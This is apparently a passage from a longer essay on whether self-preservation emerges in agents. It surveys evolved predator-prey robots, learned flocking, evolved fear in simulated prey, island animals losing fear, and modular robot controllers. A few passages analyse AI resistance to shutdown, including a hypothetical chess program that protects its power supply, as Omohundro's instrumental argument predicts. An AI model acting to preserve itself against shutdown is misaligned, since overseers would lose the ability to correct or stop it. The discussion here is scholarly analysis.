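A guided missile is a hard case for the constitutive view. It senses its target and steers towards it, even when the target moves. It is an agent by the textbook definition, and it seems to have a goal. Yet it does nothing to maintain itself, and it destroys itself when it succeeds. A chess program raises the same problem, because it chooses its moves skilfully but none of them helps to keep the computer running.

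Defenders of the view reply that neither machine has a goal of its own. Engineers decided that hitting the target counts as success, and the missile loses nothing by missing. Jonas argues that people also decide what counts as one artefact, whereas an organism marks itself off from its surroundings. Barandiaran and colleagues add that some systems must define themselves, because if every agent needed an observer to say where it begins and ends, that observer would need another, without end. In *Emergence and Autonomous Agency*, Barandiaran (2025) continues to defend agency as organised autonomy, from the simplest cell-like systems to human beings.

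The reply is a good answer to Man and Damasio's question of whose goals a machine pursues. Unlike the argument from instrumental goals, it also offers an account of how survival could matter to a system for its own sake. But whether a machine will resist being switched off is a question about its behavior, and a machine can do a great deal without being an agent in this sense, just as the missile can find its target.

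The view also doesn't connect self-preservation with intelligence. To conclude from the definition that intelligent machines will maintain themselves, we would have to show that they are all agents of this kind, and none of the three theories does. The bacterium meets the definition with very little intelligence, while the chess program doesn't meet it despite playing far better than most people. Barandiaran and colleagues present their definition as a proposal that researchers may have to revise in the light of experiments and models.

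Suppose a future chess program discovers that it can't win games without electricity and starts to protect its power supply. Its calculations would then depend on the power, and the power would depend partly on its calculations. The program would be closer to the self-maintaining network that the definition requires, and a defender of the constitutive view might now call it an agent. But it would have started protecting its power supply before it met the definition, and it would have done so to win at chess, as Omohundro predicted.

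## Predator and prey robots evolved together

A predator is a harder danger to deal with than a draining battery because it can evolve too. When prey become harder to catch, only the predators that still catch them leave copies, so later prey have to escape better hunters. The biologists Richard Dawkins and John Krebs called this escalation an arms race. An arms race might produce elaborate survival behaviour in prey that start with almost none, because the predators start out as clumsy as the prey.

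### The hunt and its score

Floreano and Nolfi (1997), in *Adaptive Behavior in Competing Co-Evolving Species*, simulated two Khepera robots in a bare square arena 47 cm wide. The predator had a camera with a 36-degree field of view, in which the prey appeared as a black spot against the white walls. The prey had no camera but could drive twice as fast. Both robots had infrared sensors that detected objects within about 3 cm, with gaps in coverage on each side towards the rear.

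Two populations of 100 controllers, one of predators and one of prey, evolved for 100 generations. Each controller met ten opponents, the best from each of the other population's ten previous generations. A trial ended when the predator touched the prey, or after 500 steps, which would take real robots 50 seconds. If trial $k$ lasted $T_k$ steps, the two fitness functions were

$$F_{prey} = \frac{1}{10}\sum_{k=1}^{10}\frac{T_k}{500}, \qquad F_{predator} = \frac{1}{10}\sum_{k=1}^{10}\left(1-\frac{T_k}{500}\right).$$

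Prey scored more the longer they stayed free, and predators scored more the sooner they made contact. Nolfi and Floreano simplified the score in *Co-evolving predator and prey robots* (1998), giving prey 1 for escaping and 0 for being caught, and predators the reverse.

The hunt also worked with physical robots. In *Co-Evolution and Ontogenetic Change in Competing Robots*, Floreano, Nolfi and Mondada ran it on two Kheperas, with 20 controllers in each population. The 25 generations took about 40 hours.

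### Chasing, hiding and lying in wait

Early prey scored well whatever they did, because the first predators could hardly catch anything. Within 20 generations the predators had caught up, and from then on one population's scores fell as the other's rose.

In one simulated run, the predator of generation 20 tracked its target by sight while the prey drove along the walls. By generation 70 the prey turned on the spot and backed away quickly whenever the predator attacked. By generation 90 the predator instead backed slowly against a wall and waited for the fast-moving prey to come to it, a method Floreano and Nolfi call a "spider-strategy".

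The physical robots behaved in similar ways. At generation 13 the prey raced around the arena, but its sensors detected a small robot less well than a wall, so it often noticed the predator too late. By generation 20 it spun in place until the predator came close and then darted away. A predator that missed would circle and attack again until by chance it hit the prey on one of its blind sides.

Two generations later the predators had become worse. They had been finding the prey so quickly that they didn't need to avoid walls, and within a few generations they lost the ability. When the prey went back to racing along the walls, predators that missed them crashed. Selection had kept the skill only while the current opponents made it useful.

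### Strategies that come back

Nolfi and Floreano repeated their basic simulation ten times. In every run, each population switched back and forth between two broad strategies:

| | Prey waits near a wall | Prey keeps moving fast |
|---|---|---|
| Predator chases | Favours the predator | Favours the prey |
| Predator lies in wait | Favours the prey | Favours the predator |

When predators chase, fast-moving prey outrun them and take over the prey population. Predators then do better by staying still and waiting for prey to come close. Against these predators, prey are safest if they stay still too. But stationary prey are easy targets for a chaser, so chasing returns and the cycle begins again. In the best run, prey evolved fast movement at generation 21, lost it after 15 generations, and evolved it again at generations 58 and 98.

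Ordinary fitness scores don't reveal such a cycle, because each side's score depends on how good its opponents are. A steady score could mean that neither side is improving or that both are improving equally fast. Biologists call this the Red Queen effect, after the character in *Through the Looking-Glass* who has to keep running to stay in the same place.

Floreano and Nolfi found that the best predators from around generation 90 did well against the prey of their own time but could hardly catch prey from the first ten generations or from generations 35 to 50. Nolfi and Floreano tested the best robot of each generation against the best opponents of all 100 generations. Averaged over ten runs, performance in this "Master Tournament" didn't improve over the generations.

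### When progress lasts

Nolfi and Floreano tried a remedy called the Hall of Fame, in which each robot met ten opponents drawn at random from all earlier generations. Tournament performance then rose steadily. The robots used the same broad strategies as before, but successive generations refined them instead of dropping them.

Both populations also improved over the generations, without any Hall of Fame, when the prey had a camera with a 240-degree view. With its original sensors, a prey could improve a strategy only so far before it had to switch to another to beat a good predator. The camera gave it room to keep improving the same strategy.

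Even the robots that had improved did not do well against every opponent. Nolfi and Floreano took the best co-evolved robots and evolved new opponents from scratch against each one alone. In nearly all of their set-ups, the new opponents soon evolved to beat it. Many of these hunts may have no single best way to escape, only strategies that work against particular predators.

One exception occurred in an arena with 13 obstacles, where each robot carried a lamp and could sense the other's light. The best prey waited until the predator was about 10 cm away before fleeing. When new predators evolved against one of these prey, they failed in 8 runs out of 10, catching it less than 15% of the time. The first generation of predators almost never caught it, so they all scored zero and selection couldn't favor the better ones. Predators that had evolved alongside such prey did better because they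 had started with prey they could catch. Evolving against an opponent that gradually improves can therefore produce skills that wouldn't evolve against the finished opponent from the start.

More than twenty years after the first experiments, *Long-Term Progress and Behavior Complexification in Competitive Co-Evolution* (Simione and Nolfi, 2019) reported progress that accumulated over a much longer period. The simulated robots all had cameras and evolved for 150,000 generations in populations of 80. For 100 generations at a time, ten robots evolved against ten selected opponents. The algorithm then tested the resulting robots and the original 80 against all 80 opponents, and kept the best 80. This removed robots that had learned to beat the ten training opponents but had become worse against the other 70.

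At the end of the experiment, predators scored about 0.25 against prey of their own generation and about 0.6 against prey from generation 10,000. Prey scored about 0.75 and 0.9 in the equivalent tests. Robots also improved against opponents from later generations, until about generation 80,000 for predators and 120,000 for prey. A standard algorithm without the filter showed no lasting progress in any of these tests, however long it ran. Simione and Nolfi added an obstacle to the arena to see whether a more complex environment would help, but it made no difference.

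Having predators doesn't guarantee that prey will keep getting better at surviving. With the standard algorithm, prey kept adapting to the predators they currently faced, but after 150,000 generations they were no better at escaping predators in general. Robots kept improving only when they also had to do well against opponents outside their training.

### Prey that were scored on escaping

In the 1997 experiment, prey robots scored higher the longer they survived. Apart from discounting, Altman's first formula adds up the same quantity, but here it describes what the experimenters selected for, not what the robot wanted. The recharging Khepera, by contrast, got no points for staying alive.

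Because the score rewarded evasion, these experiments can't show that it arises without a reward. They do show what form it takes when rewarded. The prey evolved to wait by a wall, spin in place or back away from an attack, although nobody programmed these tactics. The score didn't reward distance either, but when Floreano and colleagues measured how far apart the robots were, they found that prey tended to keep as far away as they could. Predators waited for a good moment to attack rather than trying to stay close.

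Floreano and Nolfi also let evolution choose how much random noise to add to a controller's connections. Prey used the noise to move unpredictably, while predators gained more from connections that changed with experience during the hunt.

A prey robot does not need to represent its own future to do any of this. The infrared sensors that detected a predator also detected walls, and a physical prey robot could sense another robot only from about 1 cm away. Much of its escape behaviour could have come from a rule for avoiding obstacles that also worked on a moving predator.

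An experiment closer to the recharging one would reward the prey for something other than evasion, such as driving, and end the trial on capture. A prey robot caught at step 100 could not score in the remaining 400 steps, so evasion might evolve even though the fitness function included nothing about predators. The rules other researchers have used also vary in how directly they reward evasion.

### Flocks that form under a penalty

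*Predator-prey survival pressure is sufficient to evolve swarming behaviors* (Li, Li and Zhao, 2023) used reinforcement learning instead of evolution. Simulated prey received a reward of −1 for contact with a predator, and predators received +1. Moving and turning also carried small penalties. Three predators and ten prey trained together for 2,000 episodes of 100 steps each.

The prey began to travel in flocks. The average distance from a prey to its nearest neighbour fell from 22% to about 19% of the greatest possible distance. Li and colleagues also measured how closely neighbours' headings matched, on a scale where 1 means identical and random headings average about 0.64. The score rose from 0.65 to about 0.82, and reached about 0.96 once trained prey had formed a flock. In a comparison group that trained without predators, neither measure changed.

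The prey flocked even though nobody had rewarded them for staying together or facing the same way. The penalty, however, directly encouraged them to avoid predators. It served the purpose that inherited fear might serve in an animal, except that the researchers wrote it by hand.

"Survival pressure" is a loose name for this penalty, because capture didn't kill the prey. A captured prey stayed in the simulation, and the penalty stopped when it got away. If capture had removed the prey permanently, it would have ended all further penalties and movement costs. Since the prey had no positive rewards to lose, one with high enough movement costs might have scored better by getting caught, like the agents with negative rewards that Martin and colleagues studied.

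When Li and colleagues removed the predators after training, the prey still flocked. The researchers see this as evidence that flocking is a strategy for avoiding predators and not just the result of several prey fleeing in the same direction. It also shows that flocking had become a habit.

### Prey that reproduced by staying close

In *Open-endedness induced through a predator-prey scenario using modular robots*, Kachler and Miras (2023) did without a fitness function. They simulated 30 spider-shaped robots made of blocks and joints, initially 16 prey and 14 predators. The robots could already walk, and evolution changed the small network that steered them. When a predator caught a prey, the predator reproduced and its offspring took over the prey's body. From time to time the hungriest predator died, and the closest prey within a certain distance reproduced, with its offspring taking over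 the predator's body.

One in three new controllers was random, and the rest were inherited with mutations. If inheritance made no difference, about 66% of successful hunters would have had inherited controllers. The actual figure was 72.5%, so the predators had improved. But 65% of the prey that got caught had inherited controllers, so these were no better than random ones at avoiding capture.

The rule for reproduction probably explains much of this. A prey that fled to the far corner might live a long time, but it would seldom be the closest one to a dying predator, so it would leave few descendants. Kachler and Miras point out that the closest prey might be skilled at staying just out of reach, or might have failed to get away. They add that prey didn't die of old age, which may have weakened selection further.

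Therefore, although predators killed prey throughout, danger alone was not enough to produce better evasion. Better evasion evolves only if it increases the number of copies a controller leaves, and under these rules it had only a weak effect on that number.

### From predators to better senses

In *Behavioral Strategy Chases Promote the Evolution of Prey Intelligence* (2013), Wagner, Zaman and colleagues used digital organisms, which are small computer programs that copy themselves with occasional mutations. Each had to eat ten units of food from a grid of 251 by 251 cells before it could reproduce. An organism became a predator if its program mutated to include an attack instruction and it made a kill. The experiment had no fitness function, but dead prey left no more offspring, and prey lost a tenth of their stored food even when an attack failed.

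Prey evolved to evade predators although no experimenter scored evasion, just as recharging had evolved without being scored. Over about 19,500 generations, the rate of successful attacks on prey fell by about a third. Predators from the middle of a run also caught prey from later generations less often than prey from earlier generations.

The researchers compared 30 populations that evolved with predators with 30 that evolved without them. They defined behavioural intelligence as the share of an organism's executed instructions that used information from its sensors. It averaged 9.4% in prey that had evolved with predators and 5.0% in prey that had evolved without them. Adding barriers to the grid had no detectable effect, so a more complicated landscape didn't substitute for predators.

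The prey also used their senses to find food. When Wagner and colleagues stopped the sensors from detecting food, the fitness of prey that had evolved with predators fell by about 10%, while the fitness of prey that had evolved without them hardly changed. The two kinds of prey then competed for food in new worlds without predators. A typical population that had evolved with predators won 23.5 of its 30 contests, compared with 7 for a typical population that had evolved without them.

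Wagner and colleagues infer that the prey reused parts of their avoidance behaviour for foraging. An organism that can detect a predator and turn away has most of what it needs to detect food and turn towards it. The tests support this indirectly, by showing that the prey relied on sight to find food, but they don't show that the same instructions controlled both behaviours.

Prey without predators seldom looked for food, which is puzzling because they would also have gained from it. One reason may be that food was plentiful. An eaten cell took 100 time units to regrow, and a generation lasted about 102. If each of 700 prey ate only the ten units it needed, about 11% of the cells would be empty at any time, and a blind step would usually land on food. A sensor is also useless until an organism has evolved a way to act on what it detects. Predators may have made the early, clumsy stages of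 looking worthwhile. If so, scarce food might have done the same, but Wagner and colleagues made food scarce only in some later contests, not while the prey were evolving.

These results suggest that predation can produce intelligence, at least in the limited sense of using information to choose actions. If this also happened in animals, predation would have made them both more intelligent and more cautious. Someone who had seen only animals might then mistakenly conclude that intelligence itself causes caution. This supports Zador and LeCun's warning against expecting animal instincts in machines, since a program that became intelligent by learning to play chess would have no inherited habit of running away.

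Such a program might still have a reason to protect itself, because the argument from goals doesn't depend on how an agent became intelligent. The results also don't show that intelligence needs predators, since the prey that evolved without them also used their sensors, though less.

Skills may also transfer from foraging to avoidance. In a further test, Wagner and colleagues evolved prey in a world where they could "eat" simply by moving. Predators successfully attacked these prey about a fifth more often than prey that had to find their food. The researchers advise caution because the test required large changes to the environment. If the result holds, an agent that had already learned to sense and react for another purpose would have less to learn when something began to hunt it.

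## Whether fear evolves without predators

The prey that Li and colleagues trained avoided predators because the researchers had programmed a penalty for touching one. Animals have no programmed penalty, and the usual explanation for why mice fear cats is that mice with that fear left more young. In *Evolution of Fear and Social Rewards in Prey-Predator Relationship*, Kanagawa and Doya tried to reproduce this process by letting evolution determine whether the sight of a predator rewards or punishes an agent. They also replaced the predators with stationary pitfalls to test whether fear would evolve in response to a danger that doesn't hunt.

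### An inherited reaction to predators

The simulation adds predators to the earlier one in which agents evolved a taste for food. It holds up to 450 prey and 50 predators. Each agent can sense how close things are only within a 120-degree arc in front of it, but it can feel contact on any side.

Prey gain 1 unit of energy from each item of food. Predators eat only prey, and gain 60% of the energy of each one they catch. As before, agents use energy constantly, and their risk of dying rises with age. Here an agent also dies at once if its energy falls below 0, and a prey agent's risk of dying rises steeply when its energy is below about 15 units. There is no fitness function. Prey need about 30 units before they are likely to have a child, and predators need about 260. The child appears close to its single parent, and the birth fails if there is no free space.

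At each step an agent receives the reward

$$r_t = w_{food}\,n_t + 0.01\,w_{act}\,|a_t| + 0.1\,w_{prey}\,s^{prey}_t + 0.1\,w_{pred}\,s^{pred}_t.$$

The first two terms, for eating and for movement, are the same as in the earlier simulation, except that a predator's $n_t$ counts the prey it eats. The reading $s^{pred}_t$ is 0 if the agent sees no predator and rises as the nearest visible one gets closer, reaching 1 at contact. The reading $s^{prey}_t$ is defined the same way for prey. As before, the weights start near 0 and stay between −10 and 10.

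Kanagawa and Doya treat a negative predator weight ($w_{pred}$) in prey as fear. With a food weight of 10 and a predator weight of −10, a prey gets a reward of 10 for each item of food and loses 1 for every step it spends looking at a predator that is touching it.

Children again inherit only the weights, not what their parent learned, so a prey born with a strongly negative predator weight doesn't know how to escape. It can only learn that some movements make the punishment stop.

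The prey learns only to avoid the sight of the predator, which is narrower than a wish to survive. It could end the punishment by turning its back, but that would not make it any safer.

### Prey that feared predators and prey that followed them

Kanagawa and Doya ran the simulation five times for 10.24 million steps, each time with different random starting numbers. Many prey evolved the negative weight that biologists would expect, but prey with positive weights lived alongside them in every run. Negative weights were dominant in two runs, and positive weights were more common in two others.

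Evolution rewarded prey for looking at predators partly because some of the prey followed them around. A predator can't see behind itself, so a prey that stays at its back is fairly safe. In the 2025 version of the paper, prey with higher predator weights had a lower overall risk of being eaten, although their risk of an attack from the front was higher. Fear protected prey only from predators they could see, which excluded those coming from behind.

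Prey had the most offspring when their predator weight was either around 6 or close to −10, and fewer in between. A population starting near 0 could therefore improve by moving in either direction, which may be why the runs turned out differently.

The weight on the reward for seeing other prey mattered more. It usually climbed close to its maximum, and prey with high weights formed groups and got eaten less often. Nearly all the lineages with a negative weight for predators already had a positive weight for other prey. Kanagawa and Doya conclude that in this environment fear doesn't evolve without the reward for forming groups.

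They also varied how well the predators could hunt by giving them mouths that covered 40, 60 or 80 degrees of their front. Prey evolved more negative predator weights when the mouths were large. In one run with large mouths, the number of prey and their average predator weight both fell suddenly, which suggests that the predators had eaten many of the prey that were drawn to them. The predators died out after about 2 million steps.

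But better hunters don't always produce more fear. In another experiment, predators passed on their weights unchanged, so these stayed near 0 and the predators never became good at hunting. Fear evolved more reliably against these poor hunters than against the ordinary ones. Most of the prey also had a negative weight for other prey, so here fear evolved without any reward for grouping. Kanagawa and Doya suggest that clumsy predators are easier to avoid. They also suggest that ordinary predators, because they chase prey, lead their followers to food, while clumsy ones don't.

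Prey have a lot to gain by escaping a dangerous predator, but evolution can favour fear only if fear helps them escape and they don't lose something more valuable by keeping away. The 2025 version reports that in the default setting predators ate only about 1% of the prey, and the rest died of hunger or age. That is weak selection pressure for an experiment on the origin of fear, and it may partly explain why so many prey had no fear.

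### Pitfalls that attracted agents

The last experiment had no predators. Up to 450 agents with the same bodies as the prey lived among pitfalls that drained energy on contact, and a weight for seeing pitfalls replaced the predator weight. This weight became positive in all five runs that Kanagawa and Doya report. If any serious danger were enough to produce fear, it should have become negative.

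Agents evolved an attraction to pitfalls in both versions of the paper, although the damage from a collision differed. In the 2025 version, a collision took 50 units of energy, usually more than an agent had, and pitfalls caused over 80% of all deaths. In the 2026 revision, a collision took 10 units, so an agent with 30 units survived and could recover by eating ten items of food.

Food explains much of this. It appears at random all over the world, and agents that avoid the pitfalls leave the food near the pitfalls uneaten. As more agents stay away, more food builds up there, which gives an advantage to any agent that approaches. Food is less likely to build up around a predator because predators move. The area around a pitfall is also less crowded, which leaves more room for newborns.

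An attraction can spread even if it kills most of the agents that have it. Suppose a cautious agent lives for 100,000 steps and has a child every 50,000, while a bold one lives for only 60,000 steps but eats enough to have a child every 20,000. The cautious agent leaves two children and the bold one leaves three. In the 2025 version, agents with stronger attraction to pitfalls had more children. The world with pitfalls supported an average of 363 agents, compared with 276 prey in the default world with predators.

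An agent's own experience gives it little reason to avoid pitfalls. Losing energy carries no penalty in the reward, and an agent that dies in a pitfall can't learn from it. One that survives might learn that low energy precedes bad outcomes, since its network receives its energy level as an input. An inherited negative weight would have been the simplest protection, but selection favoured a positive one.

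### An experiment that would separate the causes

We can't conclude from the pitfall experiment that fear needs predators, because the pitfalls differed from the predators in several ways at once. They didn't move, they did a different amount of damage, food gathered around them, and they left more space for offspring. Any of these differences could have changed the sign of the weight.

Agents were attracted to pitfalls in both versions of the paper, whether a collision took away 50 units or 10. This is weak evidence that the attraction doesn't depend on the pitfalls being survivable, because Kanagawa and Doya also changed other settings between the versions. Neither version separates movement from food.

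A better experiment would vary the two independently. In half of the worlds the pitfalls would stay still, and in the other half they would drift around at random. The programmer would control the food near them by removing any surplus or by adding some. The two explanations then make different predictions about the weight for seeing a pitfall:

| Pitfalls | Food near them | If food causes the attraction | If fear needs a moving danger |
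|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | Builds up | Positive | Not negative |
| Fixed | Same as elsewhere | Negative | Not negative |
| Drifting | Same as elsewhere | Negative | Negative |
| Drifting | Extra food added | Positive | Negative |

The second and fourth rows are the informative ones. If agents evolved fear of fixed pitfalls once the surplus food was gone, fear would need neither predators nor moving hazards to evolve. Each row should include worlds where a collision removes 10 units and others where it removes 50. Newborns should appear at random free places, so that the space around a pitfall gives no advantage.

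Two further conditions would be useful. In one, pitfalls would steer towards the nearest agent at the same speed as the drifting ones, to separate the effect of being hunted from the effect of meeting something that moves. In the other, harmless markers would replace the pitfalls, with extra food around them. If agents evolved an equally positive weight for the markers, the sight of a pitfall was probably serving as a sign of food. Each condition would need more than five runs, because results varied so much between the runs with predators.

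### Tame lizards on remote islands

Many islands have few predators or none, so their animals can be roughly compared with animals that live among predators. Charles Darwin noticed that animals on remote islands often let people walk up to them. He thought they had lost the habit of escaping because they no longer needed it and keeping it put them at a disadvantage.

Cooper, Pyron and Garland (2014), in *Island tameness*, tested whether island lizards are generally less wary than mainland ones. They collected published measurements, for 66 island and mainland species, of how close a researcher walking steadily towards a lizard got before it fled. The analysis accounted for body size and approach speed, because larger lizards and those approached faster flee sooner. Island lizards let people come closer than mainland lizards did, and people could get closer on islands further from the mainland.

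Mammals that hunt lizards are often missing from remote islands, so this is the pattern Darwin's explanation predicts. But Cooper and colleagues didn't count predators, and they say their evidence doesn't directly show that reduced predation caused the tameness. Lizards might be reluctant to leave a meal on an island where food is scarce, for instance, or each generation might learn that people are harmless. The island lizards also still ran away, but they waited longer to do so.

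Some island animals aren't tame. *High Antipredatory Efficiency of Insular Lizards* reports that 58% of the lizards researchers chased on seven islands escaped, compared with 14% on the nearby peninsula. The paper's subtitle suggests that excessive collecting by people may be the cause. If so, the collectors were acting as predators, and the result fits Darwin's explanation. *Paradoxical Exception to Island Tameness* describes an island population of rattlesnakes that is more defensive than its mainland relatives. Fear probably depends on which dangers are present, since living on an island doesn't remove it by itself.

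### Quolls that lost their fear in 13 generations

The northern quoll is a spotted, kitten-sized marsupial that hunts small animals in northern Australia. It dies if it attacks a cane toad, a poisonous species that people introduced. In 2003 conservationists moved some quolls to an island with no toads, dingoes or cats. Jolly, Webb and Phillips (2018), in *The perils of paradise*, tested their descendants after only 13 years, or 13 quoll generations.

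*Species found to lose fear of predators after 13 generations* (Yirka, 2018) describes an experiment in which quolls had to put their snouts through holes in a box to reach food. The researchers lined some of the holes with dingo or cat fur. Quolls caught on the mainland avoided the holes that smelled of predators, but quolls from the island did not.

Jolly and colleagues also tested young born in captivity, because the wild mainland quolls might have learned to avoid predator smells from close encounters with dingoes. The captive-born offspring of mainland quolls avoided the smells too, while captive-born island quolls did not. The avoidance was therefore most likely inherited, like the weights in the simulation. But this evidence comes from only one island, so it is like a single run of an experiment.

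Thirteen generations is surprisingly fast for the loss of a trait that had merely become useless, since such a trait should disappear slowly, as random mutations accumulate. *Rapid evolution in predator-free conservation havens* (Jolly and Phillips, 2020) proposes that selection was removing it. With nothing to hunt them, the quolls outgrew what the island could support within four years. They then had to compete for food, and a quoll that spent time watching for dingoes, or avoided unfamiliar things, ate less than one that didn't.

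The same trade-off seems to have applied around the simulated pitfalls. In both cases, cautious individuals left food for bold ones. But the pitfalls were dangerous and the island wasn't, so the quolls lost nothing by being bold until people took them back to the mainland.

Dingoes killed many of the quolls returned to Kakadu. The quolls had been trained to avoid toads, as Greg Hunt, the minister then responsible, describes in his statement *Toad-smart quolls released in Kakadu*. Yirka blames their deaths on dingoes and not on toads, but a fact sheet from the Australian Department of Agriculture attributes six deaths to dingoes and four to toads in one release, and one to dingoes and five to toads in the next.

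Jolly, Webb and colleagues (2020), in *Training fails to elicit behavioral change in a marsupial*, tried to teach captive island quolls the fear of predators that they no longer inherited. They repeatedly gave foraging quolls an electric shock through the cage floor whenever a live dingo or dog was present. Afterwards the quolls were no better at avoiding dingo scent. The researchers think either that this method was ineffective or that animals that no longer recognise a predator are very hard to train in captivity.

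The training's failure makes it harder to say what the quolls had lost. They might have cared as much as ever about staying alive but not known that dingoes kill quolls. In that case, training should have helped if they connected the shock with the dingo and the dingo with its smell. But the experiment doesn't show that they made either connection.

### When predators return, and when one remains

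The reverse experiment gives better evidence that predators cause caution. Jolly, Smart and colleagues (2020), in *Trophic cascade*, followed four populations of rodents called melomys after quolls arrived among them, along with three nearby populations that had no quolls. Within months, the populations with quolls were shyer and fewer of their members survived. They were wary of new things in general at first, but over the next two years they developed a more specific aversion to the smell of predators.

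The rodents also ate fewer seeds each where there were quolls. Caution therefore meant less food here too, but now it was worth the loss. The speed of the first change suggests that the rodents adjusted during their own lives or that the quolls ate the boldest ones, and probably both happened.

Losing one predator often weakens an animal's defences much less than losing them all. According to the multipredator hypothesis, animals keep their defences as long as something still hunts them, because the same alertness works against several enemies. *Overcoming the phantoms of the past* describes evidence for this in kangaroos and wallabies, which lost their defences quickly only where all the predators had gone. *What Need for Speed?* reports a similar pattern in island lizards, which sprint slowest on islands with no predators and stay fast where there is even one type of predator.

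Some defences last far longer. According to *Overcoming the phantoms of the past*, California ground squirrels can still recognise rattlesnakes more than 70,000 years after the two became separated. Perhaps this ability persists because recognising snakes does a squirrel little harm, whereas a quoll that avoids a food source because of its smell goes hungry. An animal can therefore fear a predator that its lineage has not met for thousands of generations.

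### What remains without predators

Animals without predators still look after themselves in other ways. *How to behave when marooned*, a review of island behaviour, includes a comparison of 14 species of kangaroos and their relatives in which the island animals were less wary and spent more time feeding. Chipmunks on an island in Michigan were less vigilant than mainland ones, but they still adjusted their vigilance to the type of cover around them. The quolls fed and bred well enough to fill their island.

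They also respond to harm. *Physiological effects of tourism and associated food provisioning in an endangered iguana* reports that a stress hormone rose in island iguanas when researchers caught and held them for half an hour. Nobody selected these iguanas for tameness, so the result shows only that living on an island doesn't necessarily remove this response. The toad training is a more direct comparison. According to Greg Hunt's statement, toad-trained females from an earlier release survived and reproduced, although toads still killed several trained quolls in the later releases. It seems easier to teach quolls to avoid dangerous prey than to avoid predators.

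The simulations also suggest that food-seeking doesn't depend on predators. In the earlier one, agents evolved an attraction to food without any predators. In the later one, prey evolved to give food almost the same weight whether or not their predators could evolve, though their reactions to predators and to each other differed greatly. Floreano and Mondada's robots also evolved to recharge without predators, since a body that runs out of energy is already under pressure to find more.

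Fear of predators is therefore the part of self-preservation that depends on their presence. Selection produces it where predators are present and escape works, and can remove it within a few generations when they leave. Keeping fed and avoiding other kinds of damage don't depend on predators, but avoiding damage evolves less reliably than feeding, because a living thing can often get more food by risking injury. Among the agents around the pitfalls, evolution favoured those that went closer despite the danger.

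## How survival behaviour is divided among modules

The quolls that lost their fear of dingoes on an island kept feeding and breeding there. This is easier to explain if animals have several separate self-preserving responses than if a single drive to survive produces them all. A robot's controller can also consist of modules that each handle one kind of situation or need and can work largely on their own. Whether an agent has one drive or many responses matters most when it meets a danger that none of its responses covers, such as an off switch.

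### Layers that a designer chose

In the early 1980s, most AI researchers thought that a mobile robot needed a sensing system to build a model of the world, a planning system to decide what to do, and an execution system to carry out the plan (Gat, 1998, *On Three-Layer Architectures*). Such a robot can't dodge a chair until information about the chair has passed through all three systems.

Brooks (1986), in *A Robust Layered Control System for a Mobile Robot*, divided control by behaviour. The lowest layer keeps the robot from touching objects, and the next makes it wander. Successively higher layers explore, build maps, notice changes in the surroundings and make plans. All the layers run at once, so a lower layer keeps working even when a higher one takes over by suppressing its output. Brooks used the system to control a robot that wandered around laboratories and computer rooms.

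Suppose such a robot is exploring, and someone steps in front of it as it heads for a doorway. The collision layer turns the robot away, although it has no information about the doorway or why the robot was going there. If the map-building layer breaks down, the robot still avoids people.

Avoiding collisions is the only form of self-preservation on Brooks's list of levels. No level covers recharging or staying switched on. Someone who reached the off switch from behind could turn the robot off without any layer responding. If the hand came from the front, the robot might back away, as it would from a cardboard box, and an observer could easily mistake this for resistance to shutdown.

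### Modules that no designer chose

Terms such as "avoid" and "approach" describe a robot's behaviour as an observer sees it. Nolfi (1996), in *Using emergent modularity to develop control systems for mobile robots*, tested whether evolution would divide a controller into modules that match such terms. He gave a Khepera robot a gripper and the task of clearing five small cylinders from a walled arena by dropping them over the wall. The robot had to approach cylinders and avoid walls when its gripper was empty, and do the reverse when it was carrying a cylinder.

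Nolfi compared five types of neural network, two of them modular. In the designed version, one module controlled the robot when the gripper was empty and another when it was full. The other had two modules for each of its four outputs (the two wheel speeds, picking up and releasing). Each module had a "selector" neuron, and the module with the more active selector controlled the output at any given moment. Evolution set the connections to the selectors as well as to the outputs, so it determined both what each module did and when that module was in control.

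Nolfi ran evolution ten times for each type of network, for 1,000 generations in simulation, and then tested the best controllers on the real robot. Of the 10 controllers with the evolved division, 7 cleared all five cylinders without a mistake such as hitting a wall or trying to pick one up. For each of the other types, including the designed division, only 1 or 2 out of 10 did. The difference was smaller in simulation, where all but the simplest networks performed well by the end. The evolved division reached good performance sooner and lost less of it on the real robot.

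The comparison between evolution and a designer is imperfect because the network with the evolved division had about twice as many connections to adjust as the one with the designed division. Nolfi points out that the extra connections made evolution's search harder, but they also widened the range of solutions it could find.

The evolved modules did not match the designer's categories. One of the most successful robots used a single module for three of its outputs and switched between two modules only for the right wheel. It used both right-wheel modules when approaching cylinders, avoiding cylinders, approaching walls and avoiding walls. One drove the wheel backwards and the other forwards. Which one was in control depended mainly on the angle and distance of the nearest object and whether it was a wall or a cylinder.

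From most positions, the robot can't distinguish a wall from a cylinder by its sensor readings, so it can respond to both in the same way. It needs different responses only in a few positions where similar readings require opposite movements, and Nolfi found that the robots switched modules mostly there. A separate "avoid walls" module would have been easy to evolve, but the mechanism it needed to recognise walls would have been difficult.

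Evolved modules can be more specialised than this. In *Duplication of Modules Facilitates the Evolution of Functional Specialization*, Calabretta, Nolfi and colleagues compared networks with no modules, networks with modules built in from the start, and networks in which evolution could add a module by copying an existing one. Copying made it easier for modules to take on distinct jobs. How closely modules match recognisable behaviours may therefore depend on how the modules arise.

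### The escape module in Ms. Pac-Man

Nolfi's robots had no predators, but in the video game Ms. Pac-Man, four ghosts chase the title character through a maze while she eats pills. Eating one of the four "power pills" lets her eat the ghosts for a short time, so she has to switch between fleeing and chasing. In *Evolving Multimodal Behavior With Modular Neural Networks in Ms. Pac-Man* (2014), Schrum and Miikkulainen evolved networks to play the game, and they extended the work in *Solving Multiple Isolated, Interleaved, and Blended Tasks through Modular Neuroevolution* (2016).

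The fitness functions counted only the pills and ghosts Ms. Pac-Man ate. But she had only one life, so a ghost that caught her ended her chance to score, and evasion evolved even though it earned no points itself. The researchers did help by giving her a sensor that counted the junctions she could reach before any ghost.

The obvious division is one module for dangerous ghosts and another for edible ones, and Schrum and Miikkulainen built this into some networks. They also built a version with a third module for when both kinds were in the maze, which happens because a ghost that Ms. Pac-Man has eaten soon comes back as a threat. In other networks, each module had a "preference neuron", and the module whose preference neuron was most active chose the next move. Evolution could then divide the game among the modules in any way that worked.

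Some of these networks evolved roughly the same division as the designers had chosen, but the best evolved a different one, in which a general module was in control more than 95% of the time. This module ran from dangerous ghosts, ate pills and chased edible ghosts. The other module took over when ghosts had nearly surrounded Ms. Pac-Man.

In the 2016 experiments, Schrum and Miikkulainen tested the best network from each run in 1,000 more games. They also tried two simpler versions of Ms. Pac-Man. In one, ghosts that she had eaten stayed away until the others were no longer edible. In the other, eating pills and eating ghosts were two separate games. The average scores fell into these ranges:

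| Version of the game | Separate modules for dangerous and edible ghosts | General module plus escape module |
|---|---|---|
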